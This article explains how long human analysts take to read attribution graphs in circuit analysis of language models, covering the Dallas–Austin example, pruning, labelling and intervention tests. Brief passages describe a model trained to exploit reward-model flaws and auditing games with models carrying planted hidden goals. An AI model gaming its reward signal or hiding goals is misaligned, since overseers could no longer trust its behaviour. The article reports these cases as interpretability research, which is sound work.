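# How analyst time limits circuit analysis of language models

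## How a single prompt is explained with an attribution graph

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining why a language model gave a particular output by tracing the steps inside the model that led to it. A computer maps these steps in an attribution graph, which a person then has to read. According to Anthropic's summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the reading took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. This figure covers the analyst's working time and excludes computer running time.

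### What goes into the graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities using two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one usually serves several unrelated functions. Researchers usually guess that this happens because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

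Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using more readable parts. Those parts are features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept or pattern, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. The largest transcoder they built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on any one token. Put the transcoder where the MLP layers were and the result is a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original. (Transcoders are not the only option. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, worked with a model's raw neurons and got results analogous to one of Anthropic's case studies.)

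The transcoder's output doesn't exactly match the real one, so for each prompt the software adds correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference. With them, the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, which mark how much of the computation the features miss. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved there. More recent tools are meant to address this. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has redrawn the example below with extra nodes for attention.

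An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt and one output. It has four kinds of nodes: prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate output tokens. Each link between two nodes has a number showing how strongly the first pushed the second up or down.

### The eight stages

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a free software library for this method, count four steps: break the model's activity into features, find the features that matter to the output, visualise and annotate them, and intervene to check the interpretation. A finer division is more useful for asking where the time goes. For one prompt, and with a transcoder already trained, the stages are:

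1. Choose the prompt and the output to explain.
2. Compute the graph.
3. Prune it, removing the nodes and links that contribute least to the output.
4. Label the nodes that remain.
5. Group nodes that play the same role into supernodes, each with one label.
6. Trace the paths from the prompt to the output.
7. Test the result with interventions, which change chosen features in the real model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.
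8. Write up the explanation.

Software does stage 2 and nearly all of stage 3. In the original method, people do the rest.

### From Dallas to Austin

The standard worked example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both routes would produce the same word, but they should produce different graphs, which makes this prompt a good choice at stage 1.

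Computing the graph (stage 2) means putting a number on every link. With attention fixed and features in place of neurons, the direct effect of one feature on another is a plain multiplication. Call the source feature s and the target t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the source to the target. As an invented example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The sum of the contributions from every link into the "Texas" feature is the input that determines whether the feature becomes active, and how strongly. The software works backwards from the output, node by node, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

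Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, far too many to look at. The pruning algorithm (stage 3) scores each node by its influence on the output through every route, direct or indirect. It takes the absolute value of each link and rescales the links entering each node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies the links along each route and adds up the results. If the matrix A holds the rescaled links, the total is A + A² + A³ and so on. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of all the influence, then prunes links in a similar way with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

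The researchers in the Claude study call their pruning thresholds arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects how much an analyst has to read. On a prompt about an acronym, a 95% threshold left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Their measure of how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. They also tagged some nodes of interest by hand so that the software would keep them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) pruned much more heavily. They ran a Dallas prompt almost identical to the Claude study's through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a 40% threshold left 42 features.

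In stage 4, the analyst works out what each surviving feature represents. Clicking on a node opens a panel showing snippets of text on which the feature was most active, the output tokens it most directly promotes, and the nodes it is most strongly linked to. Some features are easy to interpret. In the Dallas graph, four features responded most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another responded to "capitals", to questions about state capitals and to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and yet another responded to phrases for "capital" in several languages.

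Some features are easy to mislabel. One was active on text about various landmarks in central Texas, which suggests a label like "Texas landmarks". But the token it promotes most strongly is "Austin", which is what matters on this prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues put it under "say Austin". Another feature's top output tokens looked unrelated to anything, but it was often active just before the name of a national capital such as Warsaw or Canberra, so they put it under "say a capital". The analyst has to weigh both the text examples and the output tokens against the feature's place in the graph, because neither is enough alone.

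Grouping (stage 5) takes even more judgement. The "Texas" supernode collects features for various Texas-related contexts, including the state's law and government. Law is irrelevant to the Dallas question, but on this prompt the features together represent Texas. On a prompt about state legislation, the law and government feature could belong in a different group. Ameisen and colleagues give a clearer example from their acronym prompt, where three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They belong together because only the initial D matters on that prompt. A group is therefore a claim about the role of some features in one prompt, and an analyst can't simply reuse it on the next.

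With its nodes labelled and grouped but nothing yet tested, the Dallas question is an annotated prompt.

### Tracing and testing

The interface adds up the links between groups, so at stage 6 the analyst can follow a handful of arrows instead of thousands. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features. In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through "say Austin". "Dallas" also links to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas". Both of the original guesses were therefore partly right, since the graph has a two-step route and a shortcut.

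The explanation so far describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original model by different means. Until stage 7, it is a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before running any interventions. This matters because an analyst who has seen the results could adjust the groups to fit them.

In the first tests, the researchers suppressed a group of features in the real model by setting each one to minus two times its normal value, then let the model finish the sentence. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values rather than zero to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture each mechanism only in part. With nothing suppressed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. With "Dallas" suppressed, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell while "say a capital"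 stayed about the same, and the leading answers became other state capitals, Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The researchers also hold attention fixed during the test, and the changed features affect their immediate neighbours through the same weights used to build the graph. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, this nearly guarantees that "Texas" will fall after "Dallas" is suppressed. Effects further along are more informative, especially changes in the words the model outputs, because these depend on the real model's later layers.

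Suppression has another weakness, which is that damaging almost any part of a system will change what comes out. A swap is harder to explain away. If "Texas" really is an intermediate step, replacing it with another state should produce that state's capital and nothing else. To get a replacement, the researchers went back to stage 1 with a second prompt, the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and worked through to a second graph, which ran from Oakland to California to Sacramento. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 97%. They repeated the trick with four other places:

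| City in the second prompt | Group put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the added group | Top answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three replacements that aren't US states had to be applied much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their features fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a state. Even so, all five swaps produced the predicted answer, which strongly supports the intermediate step, much more so than the suppressions do. But for each swap, someone first had to find and identify features from another prompt.

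*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, later reported both the route through Texas and the shortcut in another model, Gemma-2-2B. Patel and colleagues tested the same model on 100 two-step questions about the capitals of states and countries. Where they found a group for the intermediate place, suppressing it made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made that answer more likely.

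A prompt counts as explained once its annotated graph has passed at least one intervention test. The Dallas question has passed several. Many prompts never get that far, sometimes because error nodes block the path back from the output. The method's yield is the share of attempted prompts that end in a satisfying explanation. Since May 2025 anyone has been able to generate and annotate graphs for small open models on Neuronpedia, using software that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review. Generating a graph completes only stages 2 and 3, and the graph must still be annotated and pass an intervention test before the prompt is explained.

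The reader finally sees a diagram of a few labelled boxes and arrows (stage 8). Lindsey and colleagues describe their own diagrams as highly distilled and subjective simplifications, and they publish the fuller interactive graphs next to them. Even the full graph covers only one answer to one prompt. The joint review compares it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores facts about places in general. Explaining a behaviour, which is a pattern in what a model does across many prompts, such as refusing a certain kind of request, takes more than a single graph.

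## The hours researchers report

Published estimates of the human time needed for one explanation range from under ten minutes to several days, in large part because researchers measured different things. Some counted the time until they could see the main mechanism, some counted the time to label and group a graph, and researchers at OpenAI counted the time to explain and test a whole task in a model they had designed to be readable. All the numbers are round estimates, mostly mentioned in passing.

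### Estimates for a single prompt

Anthropic estimated that analyzing the circuits its researchers could see took a few hours, but it didn't separate the time spent reading a graph from the time spent testing the result.

Lindsey and colleagues published a more detailed estimate the same day. They wrote that a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up validation can take additional time. The two estimates are compatible if Anthropic's few hours include some testing. An expert would then get roughly as far as an annotated prompt in one to two hours and reach an explained one in a few hours. This is an interpretation, since neither estimate came with a list of stages.

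Anthropic's summary presented the few hours as a limitation that better tools would have to overcome, while Lindsey and colleagues presented their one to two hours as an advantage, "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch. Both descriptions can be true, but someone arguing that a method is quick will tend to remember the sessions that went well.

Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of one to two hours also covers only the prompts where their method gave them satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. It leaves out the time they spent on the other prompts. An analyst might drop a hopeless graph after ten minutes or struggle with it all afternoon, and the total time per successful explanation depends a lot on which is typical.

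Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes some time to learn, and they found the raw graph data not particularly useful without it. Their estimate for a "trained eye" therefore assumes a good interface and a person who already knows how to use it, and excludes the time needed to train that person.

Two later papers repeat similar numbers. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) write that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt for manual reading. They took the figure from a 2025 panel video featuring Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. Lindsey and Ameisen were also lead contributors to Anthropic's two papers on the method, so the two-hour figure may well repeat the top of their earlier range. It is therefore weak evidence that other analysts would need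 the same time.

Patel and colleagues wrote that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, citing the Claude study. The figure evidently comes from the sentence about how long the overall picture takes to become clear, which doesn't mention full annotation. An analyst can understand how Dallas leads to Austin while most of the graph remains unlabelled.

Giuseppe Birardi took much longer. Before developing the automated method in the paper with Gonçalo Paulo, he printed out feature activations for the Dallas prompt and annotated them by hand over several days. This is the only single-prompt figure that doesn't trace back to people who helped develop attribution graphs or sat on that panel, but it may not be typical of beginners. Birardi spent some of that time working out how anyone should annotate a graph, and he ended up with an idea for a new method, comparing how a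 feature responds to several related prompts. A beginner who followed an established procedure might be much faster.

### A day for a whole task

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) estimated the time needed for a larger unit of work in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections for a researcher to check.

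The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of model parts that could still perform the task. The researchers then interpreted three of the resulting circuits by hand, and they report spending "roughly a researcher-day" on each. That time included removing leftover parts that the algorithm should have removed, and changing the activity of individual parts to test their descriptions of them.

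One of the three circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another neuron's activation is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward, so the model can close the string with the same kind of mark.

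Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because more text dilutes the average. When they tested longer lists, the model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

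That prediction shows why a day per task and two hours per prompt aren't directly comparable. The bracket explanation covers every prompt of a certain kind, including prompts the researchers had never examined, whereas an attribution graph covers only one. For a task with thousands of possible prompts, a day's work comes to seconds per prompt, but that figure means little because nobody analysed those prompts separately.

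The figure of a day per task is better read as what an expert team needs under very favourable conditions, after someone has already built the model and the pruning software, than as an estimate for a task in Claude. Gao and colleagues chose their three circuits because they seemed simple. Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They also think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

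Several well-known older projects also took on whole tasks or abilities. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and Cammarata, Olah and colleagues studied the neurons that detect curves in a vision model. Projects like these involve choosing a question, developing methods and checking many inputs, so even an exact count of the person-months spent on one wouldn't convert into hours per prompt.

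The table lists the estimates. None of the sources presents its figure as logged time, so the "basis" column shows whether people made the estimate themselves or took the number from someone else.

| Source | Time | Model | Material | Who did the work | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summary | A few hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt of tens of words | Anthropic researchers | Understanding the visible circuits; testing not specified | Own estimate |
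| Lindsey and colleagues | Under 10 minutes | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt | People with a trained eye | Spotting the key mechanisms | Own estimate |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 1–2 hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt | People with a trained eye | Reaching a clear overall picture; validation is extra | Own estimate |
| Birardi and Paulo | About 2 hours | Not specified | One prompt | An experienced circuit tracer | Reading the graph | Taken from the panel video |
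| Patel and colleagues | 1–2 hours | Not specified | One graph | A researcher | "Fully annotating" the graph | Cited from the Claude study |
| Birardi | Several days | Probably Gemma-2-2B | The Dallas prompt, under ten words | Birardi | Annotating by hand and looking for a better method | Own recollection |
| Gao and colleagues | About a day | Small weight-sparse models | One whole task on short pieces of code | OpenAI researchers | Final pruning, labelling and testing | Own estimate |

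### What counts as finished

"Fully annotated" is not a clear endpoint, judging by the graphs that people have annotated. Neuronpedia hosts a human-annotated graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B. According to Birardi and Paulo, its annotator picked out 21 features and put them in five named groups. Birardi and Paulo's own graph of the same prompt on the same model had 1,182 features before grouping.

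Birardi and Paulo also calculated that about 30% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passes through the 21 features. The annotation is therefore far from complete, but it works well enough for some purposes. They took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing features for the original state and switching on the human-labelled ones. This worked for 38 of the 49 states, while randomly chosen features never worked. An analyst could reasonably stop at 21 features when looking for the main route, but would have to keep going to find everything that affected the answer.

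The Dallas graph isn't unusual in this respect. Patel and colleagues examined 15 human-annotated graphs that came with the circuit-tracer software and covered a variety of prompts. On average, the annotators had grouped about 34 features into six or seven supernodes. A graph has roughly 585 features at the pruning threshold Patel and colleagues used for the comparison, so the annotators had left more than nine in ten ungrouped.

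Suppose an analyst spends two hours on a graph and groups 34 features, or about three and a half minutes per grouped feature. At that rate, 585 features would take about 34 hours. The real figure would probably be lower, because many features are easy and an analyst who has labelled one can often recognise the next. Even so, one to two hours must be the time needed to label the features the analyst considers important, rather than every feature in a graph of that size.

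Analysts have good reasons to skip most of a graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe a large share of active features as "boring". In an addition problem, for example, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output some number. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it gets the right sum. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels let them see significant structure in a graph. An analyst can therefore stop early and still learn something useful, though two analysts may well stop at different points.

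Researchers also disagree about whether circuit analysis includes testing. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, so they consider a labelled and grouped graph finished. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating this work, describes the manual version as "extensive researcher-driven analysis" and includes targeted interventions as part of it. Gao and colleagues included their tests in the day they reported. Lindsey and colleagues left validation out of their one to two hours and gave no figure for it.

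### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic's summary, the Claude study, the panel video and the paper by Patel and colleagues all give estimates between one hour and a few hours. But these estimates trace back to a small group of people, most of whom worked on the original method, so they are closer to one group's impression of its own work than to four independent findings.

These researchers had studied many graphs by the time they wrote, and nothing suggests that their estimate of "1–2 hours" is far off for their own work. It is harder to apply to other people and other prompts. Experts are faster than newcomers, and successful analyses are probably less frustrating than failed ones. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, and they describe their published cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

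Most of these problems make the estimates too low for an organisation that wants to hire analysts and give them arbitrary prompts, but some make them too high. The Anthropic estimates date from March 2025 and reflect the tools of that time, and Lindsey and colleagues hoped to make the method faster. A team that works through many similar prompts might also save time by reusing what it learned about particular features, though it could not reuse its groups of features.

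Judging from the published figures, an expert probably needs one to two hours to annotate a short prompt where the method succeeds, and a few hours to explain one. Careful timing might change either estimate by a factor of two. For a newcomer or a randomly chosen prompt, the figures support little more than a guess that the work would take longer.

The explanation an analyst reaches may also be wrong. None of the estimates includes the hours spent reaching a convincing but mistaken explanation, and a wrong explanation reached quickly could be worse than having no explanation.

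### Timing the path to a correct answer

Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey suggest a better measure in their part of a joint review of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. They ask whether the field could systematically time how long researchers take to go from noticing a new behaviour in a model to finding and validating a correct hypothesis about it. They want to use this measure to compare tools by how much each speeds up the work.

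This measure of analyst time would start earlier and stop later than the existing estimates. It would include time spent choosing which prompts to study, working on graphs that lead nowhere and testing ideas that turn out to be false. It would also allow a fair comparison between methods. Researchers can't use hours per graph to judge whether a graph was worth the effort, because someone who simply asks the model questions and guesses the mechanism has no graph to annotate.

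Lindsey and colleagues had already made a similar argument in the Claude study. If researchers guess at a mechanism and then test the guess, the total time is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time per test. In an invented example, ten guesses at three hours each would take 30 hours. A graph that took two hours to read and led straight to the right hypothesis would cut this to five hours, including one three-hour test. If the first guess would have been right without the graph, reading it would have added two hours. Graphs should therefore save the most time on mechanisms that are hard to guess. Lindsey and colleagues think they found several such mechanisms, but they call this a subjective judgement and say they made no blinded comparison.

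The difficult part is deciding when a hypothesis is correct, as work on addition shows. Attribution graphs of a model adding two numbers tend to show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of digits. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The joint review raises the possibility that transcoders break up such geometric structure, so it never appears in the graph. An analyst could label the lookup features in two hours, pass an intervention test and still miss how the model represents numbers. Whether the analysis should end there depends on how precise an explanation needs to be, which the review leaves open.

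One way round this is to study models whose secrets someone already knows. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property and other people try to discover it. The joint review suggests building a benchmark from such models, with secrets ranging from a single word to a complex goal, and also training models on invented facts. The organisers, who know the secret, could time how long participants take to find it. But a planted secret may be easier or harder to find than something a model learned in ordinary training, so the times might not apply to real audits.

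Researchers in other fields have timed similar work. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) followed people as they tried to work out what a computer chip does from its netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. This task is fairly similar to reading an attribution graph. The researchers recorded how long participants spent in each of three phases, and when they inspected components by hand or used scripts. Every participant went through all three phases, but the amount of manual inspection varied widely between participants. If circuit analysts vary as much, timing one or two experts won't be enough, and a useful study would need to give the same graphs to a larger group that includes newcomers.

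## Where the time goes within one analysis

No published study of attribution graphs seems to time the stages separately. Lindsey and colleagues come closest, with one estimate for spotting the key mechanisms and another for reaching a clear picture. But these are levels of understanding, and an analyst could reach either one with some labelling, grouping and tracing still to do. Readers have to infer how long each stage takes from published walkthroughs and the sizes of the graphs that people read.

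### Before the reading starts

Choosing the prompt and output (stage 1) was probably quick for the Dallas question. It takes longer when the behaviour of interest is spread over a whole reply, because a graph explains only one output token and the analyst has to find the token where the behaviour begins. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a system that scores replies during training. One flaw was that poems scored higher when followed by a rhyme about the task itself. The model added such a rhyme about 85% of the time, and Lindsey and colleagues built their graph for "And", the rhyme's first word. A graph for a later word might have explained little beyond rhyme and grammar.

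Computing the graph (stage 2) takes almost none of the analyst's time, because the analyst can do other work while the machine runs. Neuronpedia produces a graph for a custom prompt in a few seconds. Birardi and Paulo's whole automated pipeline, which also measures every feature on several extra prompts, took 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single graphics processor. Computing can cost a lot of money, which is why Ameisen and colleagues limited one evaluation to 260 prompts.

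Pruning (stage 3) takes a little more computing and one human decision, the choice of threshold. That choice takes seconds, but it probably affects the reading time more than any other decision.

### Reading the graph

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and from this point on the analyst's work takes the most time. Ameisen and colleagues designed their interface so that analysts can return to earlier nodes. According to Patel and colleagues, people often start at the output and work backwards. An analyst labels a node that pushed the output up, follows its strongest incoming link, labels the node at the other end, and decides whether the two belong together. Labelling, grouping and tracing (stages 4 to 6) therefore overlap, which makes them hard to time separately.

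How long it takes to label a feature depends a lot on its layer. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular tokens, and features in late layers mostly promote particular tokens, so both are easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work.

Even features that look easy to interpret can be misread. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that is active just before the word "Austin", like a "say Austin" feature, but makes that word less likely. They suspect, but aren't sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a feature for that word. They ran it on five other prompts, where it kept peaking on whatever small word came just before "capital", and concluded that it promotes "capital".

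Addition is a rare case where researchers can check labels like these thoroughly, because they can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that they had made "numerous mistakes" by labelling from text examples alone. For example, they thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5 when it actually detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, because such sums tended to come next in the examples. They expect the problem to be much worse for something like the many gradations of refusal. Most subjects can't be tested this completely, so some labelling may be quick only because researchers can't see the errors.

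How much grouping the analyst has to do depends on how finely the transcoder divides concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders had narrower features. A larger transcoder captures more of what the model computes, but it probably gives the analyst more near-duplicates to group by hand. The team tried clustering features by their outputs or their links in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They call the manual step labour-intensive.

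Analysts also have to decide how to handle features that are only partly relevant. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Tracing takes longer when the routes through the graph are long or numerous. Their length depends partly on the kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average route from input to output had 2.3 steps with this design, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On a similar prompt, the layer-by-layer version contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. This leaves the analyst much less to read, but the original model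 may go through some of those intermediate steps, in which case the shorter graph is less accurate.

Lindsey and colleagues found several routes running in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so an analyst who has found one plausible route may still have others to trace.

### Testing and writing up

Before a computer can run an intervention (stage 7), a person has to decide which groups to change, how strongly, and in which layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that strength mattered with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". One group, "say _A", promotes an A in the middle of the acronym. Reversing its activity hardly changed the output, but pushing it five times as hard did. A beginner who stopped after the first test might have rejected a correct label. The group's effect was weak partly because it held a single feature,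 while the group for the letter D held six.

The choice of layers matters too, and the same team usually tried several ranges and kept the one with the largest effect. Birardi and Paulo started their tests with a strength of 20 times a feature's original value, a common setting for single features, but most of their successes were near 2.4 or 6.9. They had software search for the right strength, so nobody needs to do this by hand, but a person still has to say beforehand what result would count against the explanation.

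The results then need interpreting. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. That would fit the model adding the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise taking such patterns "with a grain of salt", a caution they might not have given if they had run only one of the two tests.

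Writing up (stage 8) is also human work, and how long it takes depends on the audience. Ameisen and colleagues found it difficult to turn their graphs into a succinct story. An analyst who only has to tell a colleague whether a prompt looks suspicious could presumably write just a few sentences.

### Wrong turns in real investigations

An analysis can involve a lot of doubling back between the eight stages that the finished diagram doesn't show, as in Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyme. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. In the graph, however, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun.

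After the original hypothesis failed, they had to test a new one. They suppressed the features for the planned words and injected others, including a "green" feature found while studying a different poem. They repeated an intervention at each token and found that it worked only at the line break. Then they investigated whether the plan also affected the words in the middle of the line. They also looked at other poems and found features for planned words in only about half.

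Isaac Kauvar's contribution to the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is meant to show what a researcher can learn from a single attribution graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku was told in the prompt that it was a preschool student and was asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Kauvar's graph ran from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, and then to "I don't know".

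That is one graph, but the explanation relied on at least four more prompts. Kauvar asked the same question with no persona and with a graduate student persona, and the model answered correctly both times. Strengthening a child-speech feature on the question "How old are you?" made the model claim to be five. The preschool persona does answer when asked for the square root of 25, which complicated the explanation. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved is active for 27, even with the graduate student persona, but inactive for 25. When Kauvar switched it on for 25, the preschool persona became more likely to refuse. An analyst with only the first prompt could easily have missed that the persona and the difficulty of the problem both contribute to the refusal.

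The fullest published record of wrong turns is a study by Purvi Goel and colleagues in the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent in front of each question.

The researchers tested whether the harmful statement changed which option the model represented as true, but a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. They also considered whether attention heads still carried the right answer forward and a later layer reversed it. The heads were often attending to the wrong option, so the interference had to come earlier. The team traced it to a single refusal feature, and suppressing that feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

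They still had to explain how the refusal feature did this. They measured its interaction with the "correct answer" features, the most obvious candidates, and found almost none. The refusal feature instead interacted strongly with features for harmful phrases, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. This doesn't fully explain the effect, because suppressing a harm feature on the right answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, while strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The team left this question for later.

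Goel and colleagues don't report their hours, and a total for their 129 questions wouldn't show how long one prompt takes. The mechanism they studied also lies in the attention layers, where ordinary attribution graphs are of little use. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier graphed a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War and found that the graph left out the interesting part, which is how the model knew that 1945 was right. They got a partial answer by investigating further by hand. An analyst with a prompt like this may read the whole graph before realising that it doesn't contain the explanation.

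### How many nodes an analyst can read

Graph sizes allow a rough estimate for the labelling stage:

labelling time = nodes read × minutes per node

The table's central case assumes one minute per node, though nobody seems to have measured the real figure. That minute is meant to cover opening a node, skimming its text examples and promoted tokens, and either labeling it or deciding that it doesn't matter. An expert will dismiss many nodes faster, and a difficult feature in the middle layers could take far longer, so the table also shows 20 seconds and three minutes.

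| Nodes to read | Number | At 20 seconds | At 1 minute | At 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features grouped by hand in the public Dallas graph | 21 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 hour |
| Features grouped by hand, average of 15 reference graphs | 34 | 11 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Acronym prompt, 80% threshold (Ameisen and colleagues) | 55 | 18 minutes | 55 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Capitals prompts, 40% threshold (Patel and colleagues) | 40–80 | 13–27 minutes | 40–80 minutes | 2–4 hours |
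| Acronym prompt, 95% threshold (Ameisen and colleagues) | 236 | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Reference graphs, 70% threshold (Patel and colleagues) | about 585 | 3.3 hours | 9.8 hours | 29 hours |
| Dallas prompt (Birardi and Paulo) | 1,182 | 6.6 hours | 20 hours | 59 hours |

An analyst who spends a minute on each node can read 60 to 120 nodes in one to two hours. That is enough for a tightly pruned graph and, if the graph is small, leaves some time for grouping and tracing. Reading 585 nodes in two hours would allow only about 12 seconds for each, with no time for anything else.

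The annotators of the 15 reference graphs must have read more than the roughly 34 nodes they grouped, since they would have opened and rejected others, but nobody recorded how many. The reported hours make sense only if analysts skip or only glance at most of a large graph.

A pruning threshold alone is a poor guide to reading time. At a 70% threshold, the acronym graph had 27 nodes, while Patel and colleagues' graphs had about 585. The models, prompts and transcoders all differed. Patel and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to repeat the same concept across layers, as with the seven Copenhagen features. It is unclear how much each difference contributed, but an analyst who plans a day's work from the threshold alone could misjudge the number of nodes by a factor of twenty.

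In the graph for the acronym prompt, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% added 28 nodes and increased completeness (how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for) by 0.12. Raising it from 90% to 95% added 99 nodes but increased completeness by only 0.04. At a minute per node, each 0.01 gain in completeness takes a little over two minutes in the first case and about 25 minutes in the second.

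### What selective reading can miss

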